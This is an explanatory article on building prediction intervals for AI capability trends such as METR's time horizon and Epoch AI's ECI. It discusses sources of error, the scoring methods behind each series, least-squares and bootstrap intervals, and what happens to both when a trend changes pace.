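# Prediction intervals for AI capability trends that change pace: what locally stationary forecasting adds to single-trend extrapolation

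## What a prediction interval for an AI trend has to cover

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, a weather forecaster might predict 18 to 23 degrees for tomorrow afternoon and expect such ranges to be right nine times in ten. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) need these ranges for quantities like the computing power used to train a model or the difficulty of the tasks that the best model can complete. Many use single-trend extrapolation, which means fitting one straight line to the whole history of a series, usually on a logarithmic scale, and extending it.

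Two series come up often. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model estimated from its results on many benchmarks. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon trend has changed pace, and the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist reports the same of the ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). A prediction interval around a single trend line therefore has to allow for changes in pace as well as the scatter of past points.

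### Log scales and doubling times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On a linear axis, a series like that stays close to zero for years and then climbs steeply. METR's estimates run from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady doubling gives a straight line, and the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 spans six and a half doublings. Analysts also use a log scale for training compute, which doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018 according to an estimate cited by Kwa and colleagues.

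With logarithms to base 2, the slope of the line is a number of doublings per period. For quarterly data,

doubling time in months = 3 ÷ (doublings per quarter).

A slope of 0.4 doublings a quarter means a doubling time of 7.5 months, or growth of about 3 times a year. A slope of 0.8 means a doubling time of 3.75 months, or growth of about 9 times a year. Because the doubling time is inversely proportional to the slope, a symmetric range for the slope gives an asymmetric range for the doubling time. For example, a slope of 0.4 with a range of 0.3 to 0.5 gives a doubling time of 7.5 months with a range of 6 to 10 months.

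Intervals forecast on a log scale also have to be converted back to ordinary units. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, points out that a forecaster can convert the two limits directly, and the range keeps its stated probability. Suppose the forecast for a time horizon is 10 on a base-2 log scale of minutes, give or take 1. In ordinary units that is 1,024 minutes, with a range from 512 to 2,048. The converted middle value is the median outcome, but it is lower than the average outcome.

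### A range for the line and a range for the next model

A forecaster may want to know where the trend line will be a year from now, or where the next model will fall. The range for the line is a confidence interval, the kind used for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a slope. The range for the next model is a prediction interval, which has to be wider because individual models scatter around the line.

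In an invented example, the height of the line a year ahead has a standard error of 0.3 doublings, and single models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% confidence interval for the line reaches 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49 doublings to either side, or from 0.71 to 1.41 times the central forecast. For the next model, the two errors combine to √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67, so the 90% prediction interval reaches 1.10 doublings to either side, or from 0.47 to 2.15 times the central forecast. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval would still reach at least 0.99 doublings to either side because single models would still scatter around the line.

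The bands on published AI charts often show uncertainty in the fitted trend line. Kwa and colleagues shade a 95% confidence interval obtained by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, which describes how far the trend might have moved if METR had drawn other tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, also fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons, but it resamples the models instead, 10,000 times, and states that its bands leave out the uncertainty in the task sample. The two bands therefore reflect different errors, and neither includes how far the next model may fall from the line.

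The label on a range is not a reliable guide to what it covers, which depends on the errors the forecaster included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, extends a straight line by three years to October 2028 and forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks. It gives a "95% CI" of 2.6 to 30 weeks, although the target is a future value. Chatfield noted in the 1990s that some textbooks used "confidence interval" for both confidence and prediction intervals.

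### Coverage

The coverage of a forecasting method is the share of its prediction intervals that contain the outcome. Its 90% intervals are well calibrated if their coverage is about 90%. A single interval either contains the outcome or misses it, so measuring coverage takes many forecasts.

Statisticians in other fields have measured how often prediction intervals contain the actual outcome, and they usually find that the intervals are too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a common family of methods that gives recent data more weight, may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Intervals can be too narrow even when a series never changes pace. *Five different sources of error* (2016) describes a test on 10,000 artificial series of 100 observations each, all generated by one known process that stayed the same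 throughout. Software fitted a model to the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. When it was given the correct form of the model, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When it had to choose the form from the data, coverage was noticeably lower, and it declined as the forecasts reached further ahead.

An interval that is too narrow misleads whoever plans by it. Someone who relies on 90% intervals with a true coverage of 60% expects one outcome in ten to fall outside them, but four in ten do. An interval can also be too wide to be useful. A range from one minute to one century would almost surely contain next year's best time horizon, but nobody could act on it. Chatfield observed that when 95% intervals were widened to a realistic size, some became so wide that they showed only that the future was very uncertain. Chatfield also discusses a proposal to report 50% intervals,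 which hold up better when the assumptions are wrong, but the outcome is then as likely to fall outside the range as inside it. The aim should be the narrowest interval that still achieves its stated coverage.

Average coverage can hide misses that cluster after a series changes pace. A method that issues forty quarterly 90% intervals and misses four times has exactly the right coverage, even if all four misses fall in the year after a change of slope. The coverage level of each interval in a band also applies only to that interval's date. With twelve monthly 95% intervals and independent errors, there is a 46% chance that at least one outcome falls outside its interval. Errors from forecasts made on the same day tend to go in the same direction, which lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%.

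### Five sources of error

A prediction interval for the next point in an AI trend has to cover five sources of error: measurement noise, the scatter of models around the trend, uncertainty in the slope, the wrong choice of curve, and a break in the trend after the last data point. *Five different sources of error* gives a similar list for time series in general, and adds that standard intervals usually include only the random error of single observations. For any method, it is most useful to check which of the five sources its intervals include.

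Measurement noise is large in this field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on 228 tasks and finds the task length at which the model is equally likely to succeed or fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans about two doublings, or some sixteen months of progress at a doubling time of 7.5 months. Noise affects the slope of the trend less than it affects the single points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the intervals for single models widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

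Models would scatter around the trend even if every measurement were perfect, because developers release models of different sizes, for different purposes and at irregular dates. In past data, each model's distance from the trend line combines this scatter with measurement noise. Forecasters need to separate the two when they are predicting a model's true capability rather than METR's next published estimate, because the interval should then exclude the new model's measurement error.

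The forecast error from a misestimated slope grows with the lead time. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. Forecasts that start from the same point and use the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year and about 11 after three. Chatfield considers errors in estimated parameters minor in long series, but thinks they may matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially at longer lead times. METR's January 2026 estimates included only 11 models that were the best available when released.

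The straight line may also be the wrong curve. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend does (a hyperbolic trend grows faster than any exponential). METR also decided against an S-shaped logistic curve, because its early part looks like an exponential and small differences in the data therefore produce wildly different ceilings. That is a good reason not to fit one, but it also means that a good exponential fit is weak evidence against a later levelling-off. Even the scale is open to dispute, since Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Chatfield retells a case from the economics of oil that shows how badly forecasts can miss when the curve is wrong.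 The statistician David Draper compared ten models of the oil price, all based on data up to 1980. Their intervals for 1990 often differed greatly, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total forecast variance was the kind that an analyst normally reports after settling on one model.

Past forecast errors contain no information about a future break in the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine the loss of 13 OpenAI models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own codebase. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who knew the old slope perfectly in January 2026 would still have expected only about a seventh of the later yearly improvement. *Artificial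 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as a limit of all trend extrapolation, which assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

### Slow change and sudden change

A stationary series has a mean, a variance and a dependence between neighbouring values that do not change over time. The hourly temperature of a room with a working thermostat is roughly stationary because it varies around the same level by about the same amount. Such a series is easy to forecast, since its future will resemble its past on average. AI capability is not stationary, because it rises. Single-trend extrapolation therefore subtracts a straight line and treats whatever remains as stationary.

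Neighbouring values in a time series are often related, and an autoregressive model uses this to predict each value from the ones before it. The simplest version multiplies the last value by a constant and adds a random error. If today is four degrees warmer than normal for the season and the constant is 0.5, the forecast for tomorrow is two degrees above normal.

A locally stationary series changes slowly enough that any short stretch of it looks stationary. Das and Politis (2017), in *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series*, give the example of annual temperatures over more than a century, for which it may be unrealistic to assume that nothing about the series has changed. Within a single decade, the change is hard to see. The natural approach is to fit a time-varying autoregressive model, whose coefficients change over time, to a window of recent data. If an AI trend's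 slope has risen from 0.4 to 0.8 doublings a quarter, this fit would come to follow the new pace, while a single line through the whole history would have a slope somewhere between the two.

A structural break is a change in the process behind a series, such as a jump in its level or a change in its slope. For example, a household's electricity use jumps in the week the family starts charging an electric car at home. Slow drift describes that jump poorly, and an average over recent months will be too low until it includes enough new bills.

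Das and Politis wrote that they knew of no earlier work on prediction intervals for locally stationary series. Their intervals reach one step ahead, and the climate record they tried the method on, from a stalagmite in Oman, has 1,345 samples. AI forecasters have a few dozen noisy points at best, want to predict years ahead, and work with series that have sped up within months. It is an open question whether methods built for slowly changing series can give reliable intervals under those conditions. That depends on how many of the five errors such a method can account for with so little data.

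## Choosing the series and measuring its noise

Each point in an AI capability series is an estimate. The method used to produce it affects how noisy it is and whether it shares errors with neighbouring points. METR and Epoch AI publish enough about their methods for a forecaster to trace many of these errors before fitting a trend.

### From task runs to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 version of the time horizon uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled contractors on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a log scale) as the human time for each task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR then gives the AI model a set of tools, runs it on each task, usually six or eight times, and scores each run as a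 success or a failure.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. If β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the odds of success are h/t. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, or an 80% chance. If β is 0.5, the odds are the square root of h/t. The same model has a 67% chance on the 15-minute task, and reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than four minutes.

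METR fits h and β separately for each AI model. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To calculate confidence intervals, METR resamples families, tasks and runs many times and refits the curve to each sample. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons.

More runs of the same tasks would add little precision, because a model tends to either always solve or always fail a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction.

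### From benchmark scores to the ECI

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses a logistic curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

The paper assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. The paper estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the paper can still compare two models that never took the same test by using models that took both tests.

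The zero point and unit of this scale are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses another scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, percentage changes in the ECI are meaningless, and a forecaster should fit the trend to the ECI itself, not to its logarithm. Capability on the paper's scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an increase of one unit corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long.

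The paper estimates all the values together, so new benchmark results can change the scores of old models. A forecaster should therefore take the whole series from one edition of the index. The error bars in the original paper show how far a model's capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse, so they have no stated probability of containing the true value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaces this method with one that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

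### Training compute and chip capacity

Epoch AI also tracks the computing power used to train AI models, which is estimated by arithmetic instead of from test results. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer keeps those numbers secret, an analyst can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed that the chips achieved. Assuming a share of 30% when the real share was 40% makes the estimate 25% too low.

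Analysts estimate chip capacity by multiplying the number of chips sold of each type by that type's speed. They can do this for every quarter, so the points are evenly spaced, whereas points for training compute follow model release dates. If an analyst overestimates one company's sales by the same percentage every quarter, and that company's market share stays the same, the whole line is too high on a log scale but its slope is correct.

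### Which models to keep

A forecaster also has to choose which models to include in the series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of choosing them.

| Method | What counts as a point | Main problem for a prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | A model that beats every earlier model | The gaps are irregular and the values only rise |
| Named releases | A main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Developers decide which models get a new number |
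| Daily maximum | The best result available on each day | The series repeats the same value for weeks or months |
| Daily interpolated | Each day's value on a straight line between two records | The values depend on a release that is still to come |

Epoch AI and METR have usually kept only the models that set a record. Suppose, for example, that developers release six models two months apart, and the base-2 logarithms of their horizons in minutes are 5.0, 5.6, 5.3, 5.5, 6.4 and 6.1. The changes from one model to the next are +0.6, −0.3, +0.2, +0.9 and −0.3. Only the first, second and fifth models set records. Keeping just those three leaves a change of +0.6 over two months and a change of +0.8 over six months.

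A series of record scores omits every release that failed to beat the previous best. A standard prediction interval assumes that errors above and below the forecast are equally likely, but a new record can never be lower than the last one. The irregular gaps between records also make autoregressive models harder to apply, since they normally require evenly spaced values.

Keeping only records also selects for measurements that are too high by chance. If five equally good models have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the highest of the five results will on average be 0.58 doublings too high, or about 1.5 times the true horizon. A constant bias raises the trend line without changing its slope, but if the noise grows over time, the bias grows too and the trend looks steeper than it is.

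A record in METR's data is also only a record among the models METR measured. METR warns that its results are not a complete list of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

The daily series are much longer but contain no extra information. If a record stands for 90 days, the daily maximum repeats the same value 90 times, and software that treats those days as independent observations will give intervals that are far too narrow. Epoch AI uses interpolation so that frequent releases do not automatically look like faster progress. However, interpolated values are unsuitable for a backtest, because every value between two records depends on the later one. In a backtest, a method must forecast past data using only what was known before them.

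Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions about the pace of progress with all four methods. The choice of method has more effect on the width of a prediction interval, because each method leaves a different amount of scatter. Records are suited to forecasting the best model on a certain date. Named releases are better for forecasting a company's next main model, which may be worse than the current record.

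### How large the errors are

Measurement errors can be large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, so a forecaster who assumes a symmetric error on a log scale would misjudge both ends.

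The upper limit is so high because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated to take humans more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot. With too few of the latter, METR cannot tell whether the model is slightly or much better than the tasks can measure. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

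In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Treating such a result as "probably more than 16 hours" is safer than giving it the same weight as a well-measured point.

The method of analysis also matters more for the strongest models. METR fitted about a dozen curves to the results for Opus 4.6, and the estimated horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. In another test, METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and a flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of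 machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the true task length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

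In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, random errors in the human times widened the intervals only slightly. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Even so, the doubling time changed little. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on a log scale moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test one error that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

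### Errors that models share

METR tests models on the same tasks, so the errors in their horizon estimates are correlated. If the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model with a horizon near two hours will get an estimate that is too high. METR notes that this correlation makes comparisons between models more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

For two estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

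√(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂).

If both standard errors are 0.5 doublings and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.71 doublings. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.32.

METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show how strongly the models' errors are correlated. A forecaster can estimate this from METR's public data by drawing one random set of tasks, fitting every model's curve to that set, and repeating this many times. Each repetition also gives a trend line, and the spread of the lines' slopes shows how much uncertainty in the slope comes from the choice of tasks.

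An error that all models share moves every point by the same amount, so it does not show up as scatter around the trend line. A forecast of the next estimate METR will publish using the same tasks does not need to account for this error. But the interval needs to be wider when forecasting what the next model can actually do, because the shared error contributes to the gap between the estimate and the model's true capability.

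Shared errors can also look like a change of pace if they differ between short and long tasks. In its January 2026 task set, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Suppose the best model's true horizon is one hour, and a year later the best model's is four hours, so the true doubling time is six months. If METR measures the first model correctly but overestimates the length of long tasks by half, the second model gets a horizon of six hours and the doubling time appears to be 4.6 months. A time-varying autoregressive model would follow this apparent speed-up just as it would follow a real one.

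### When the test changes

Revisions to the set of tasks can also change the slope. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. Progress from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 4.7 doublings with the old tasks and 5.9 with the new ones. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

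METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so its long series combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. Combining them can create a jump unrelated to AI progress. We can gauge how large the jump might be by comparing the estimates for models that METR has tested with both the old and new sets of tasks.

METR changed its test again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take humans far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon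 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The longer tasks can measure models that were too capable for the old test, but they complicate the scoring of earlier forecasts. Someone who used the January tasks to predict the best time horizon at the end of 2026 may find that METR now reports a somewhat different quantity. A forecast should therefore state which version of the test will be used to score it.

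### Whether the scale itself creates the bend

Even with a fixed set of tasks, equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in capability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2. The flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used.

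METR had earlier tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, but this did not improve its predictions. It has also defended the simple logistic curve, arguing that it is easy to understand and that there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters. Sharing one curve among all models partly solves the problem of having too few tasks.

If difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability moves a model's horizon across most of that flat stretch, so the horizon rises quickly there on Nguyen and Fithian's corrected scale. They also estimated the models' abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's original ones. The same test results can therefore produce trends that bend differently, depending on whether the chart shows ability or human time.

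A more general objection is that AI capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but programming ability has no such unit. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the formula that turns test results into a score. If four models released at equal intervals score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their progress follows a straight line. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which preserves the ranking but makes progress appear to speed up.

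*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's own data but defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than humans. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

Whether the pace appears to have changed can also depend on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December 2026 about one such case. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which is calculated from a model's loss, departed from their earlier trend, while the ECI and another capability measure, the MCI, stayed on theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that let it write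 long answers.

These objections matter less for a forecast of METR's next published number. The forecaster only needs METR to keep measuring in the same way, and the interval has to cover a bend in the trend even if the scale caused it. The objections are much stronger against inferring from a steeper line that AI itself has started to improve faster.

The choice of scale also affects which curve should extend the trend. METR sees no sign of a slowdown that would count against its exponential trend, but its comparison with other curves leaves out models released since March 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the data from the January 2026 version of the test. All four fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. An interval based on only one curve leaves out the differences between those forecasts, even if the forecaster has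 carefully measured the noise in each point.

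## Computing the interval from a single trend

Calculating a prediction interval from a straight line takes a few steps of arithmetic once the forecaster has chosen a series. The width depends on how the forecaster treats past surprises. The interval widens slowly with the lead time if they were temporary departures from a fixed line, and much faster if each one permanently shifted the level of the series.

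### An invented series

A small invented series lets us compare methods by hand. It gives the base-2 logarithm of the best model's time horizon in minutes for each of twelve quarters, so an increase of 1 means the time horizon has doubled.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
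| Change | – | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Underlying trend | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The horizon grows from 1.6 minutes to about two hours. The underlying trend rises by 0.4 doublings a quarter for six quarters and by 0.8 after that, and each value lies within 0.3 doublings of it. A forecaster would see only the values, not the trend.

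Suppose the forecaster wants a 90% interval for quarter 16, a year after the last value. If the recent pace holds, the underlying trend will reach 7.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 10.4, a horizon of 22.5 hours. If the old pace returns, it will reach 8.8, or 7.4 hours. A good interval should contain both values, since the data don't rule out either.

### The least-squares interval

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. For the invented series, that line is

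value = −0.76 + 0.625 × quarter.

The slope lies between the old pace and the new one and corresponds to a doubling time of 4.8 months. The residuals are the vertical distances of the points from the line. Their squares sum to 1.99, and dividing by 10 and taking the square root gives a residual standard deviation, s, of 0.446. The divisor is 10 instead of 12 because two quantities, the line's height and slope, were estimated from the same data.

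In quarter 16 the line reaches 9.24. The prediction interval around that value is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ S).

The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the new point around the line, which more data does not reduce. The 1/n term represents uncertainty in the line's height and equals 0.083 with 12 points.

The last term represents uncertainty in the slope. In it, x is the quarter to forecast (16), x̄ is the average of the quarter numbers (6.5), and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average (143). An error in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, so the resulting forecast error grows with the distance from quarter 6.5. The term is 9.5² ÷ 143 = 0.631 for quarter 16, compared with 0.295 for quarter 13.

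The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution because s is an estimate. With a line fitted to 12 points, t is 1.812 for a 90% interval, compared with 1.645 if s were known exactly. The interval therefore extends 1.812 × 0.446 × √1.714 = 1.06 doublings to either side, from 8.18 to 10.30, or from 4.8 to 21 hours.

Leaving out the 1 would give the confidence interval for the line itself, which runs from 8.56 to 9.92. More than half of the prediction variance comes from the scatter of the new point around the line, and most of the rest comes from uncertainty in the slope.

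The interval contains 8.8, where the trend would be if the old pace returned, but not 10.4, where it would be if the recent pace continued. If the recent pace did continue, the value in quarter 16 would fall above the interval about two times in three, when this should happen only 5% of the time with a 90% interval. The error grows with the lead time. Two years ahead, the trend at the recent pace would be at 13.6, above the upper limit of 13.0.

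The formula is valid only if the underlying trend stays straight and the points scatter independently around it. The invented series does not seem to meet these conditions, because the first two points are above the fitted line, the next six are below it and the last four are above it again. Formal tests for a break are designed to detect this kind of pattern.

The change of slope also inflates s. The points scatter around the two-part trend with a standard deviation of about 0.22, half as much as around the single line. The formula treats the extra scatter as random noise, so the interval is about twice as wide as the scatter around the two-part trend justifies. The interval still fails to cover the recent pace, because its width hardly grows with the lead time, while a steeper trend moves further from the line every quarter.

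Least squares also assumes that all points are equally noisy, which is untrue of METR's recent estimates. In METR's January 2026 figures, the 95% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, or 1.4 doublings, while the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings. When Kwa and colleagues gave noisier points less weight in the original data, the slope changed little. Unequal noise is still a problem for the prediction interval, because s reflects the average noise of past estimates and the next one may be much noisier.

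### METR's bootstrap

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, draws runs within each chosen task, and recalculates the task weights.

Drawing task families first matters because results on similar tasks are not independent. One family consists of building crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can build one size can probably build another. If METR drew every task separately, it would treat these results as independent, and the interval would be too narrow.

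Each repetition gives a new set of horizons and a new trend line. After 10,000 repetitions, Kwa and colleagues took the middle 95% of the slopes. They estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval from 171 to 249 days.

The interval covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not errors from the testing setup. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, although the new horizons were all within the bootstrap intervals.

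The bootstrap also cannot reveal a mistake in the analysis, because every repetition contains the same mistake. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made the success curves too flat. According to METR, removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made the trend slightly too steep.

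The interval also describes a single slope for the whole period. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days for the models released in 2024, below the lower limit of 171 days for the full series. That estimate is uncertain because it uses few models. The two results are compatible, because drawing different tasks shows how much the average pace since 2019 might have been mismeasured, and a more recent pace can lie well outside that range.

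An error in the slope shifts the forecast more than an error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

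To forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues accounted for more sources of error than in their main chart. Besides tasks and runs, they varied the selection of models, the weights, the penalty and the human completion times. The resulting 80% interval ran from late 2028 to early 2031, and most of its width came from tasks and runs. When they used only the trend since 2024, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which neither calculation included.

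*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that capability rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, the lowest and highest slopes in that range end up 0.66 units apart, which the paper's conversion formula turns into a factor of 11 in the time horizon. The paper's published forecast interval, 2.6 to 30 weeks, is also about a factor of 11 wide. Uncertainty in the slope could therefore account for the interval's whole width, in which case the interval does not allow for scatter around the line or errors in the conversion.

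A forecaster can compute a prediction interval from METR's bootstrap lines by extending each line to the target date and adding the residual of a randomly chosen past model. The middle 90% of the results is a 90% prediction interval. It includes the scatter of models around the trend as well as the errors from tasks and runs, but it still assumes a single constant slope.

Some forecasters use judgement to correct for a possible change of pace. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but chose a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By March, Cotra considered that estimate much too low.

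### A random walk with drift

A random walk with drift moves each period by a constant plus a random shock:

value now = previous value + drift + shock.

In a random walk, each value starts from the one before it, so every shock is permanent. Suppose a new model is one doubling better than expected. The forecast for every later model then rises by one doubling. If the surprise were temporary scatter around a trend line, next year's model should still be close to that line.

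Both are plausible for AI. Developers can keep using a better training method after its discovery, so its effect should last. A lucky result on a handful of tasks is little help in predicting how the next model will perform.

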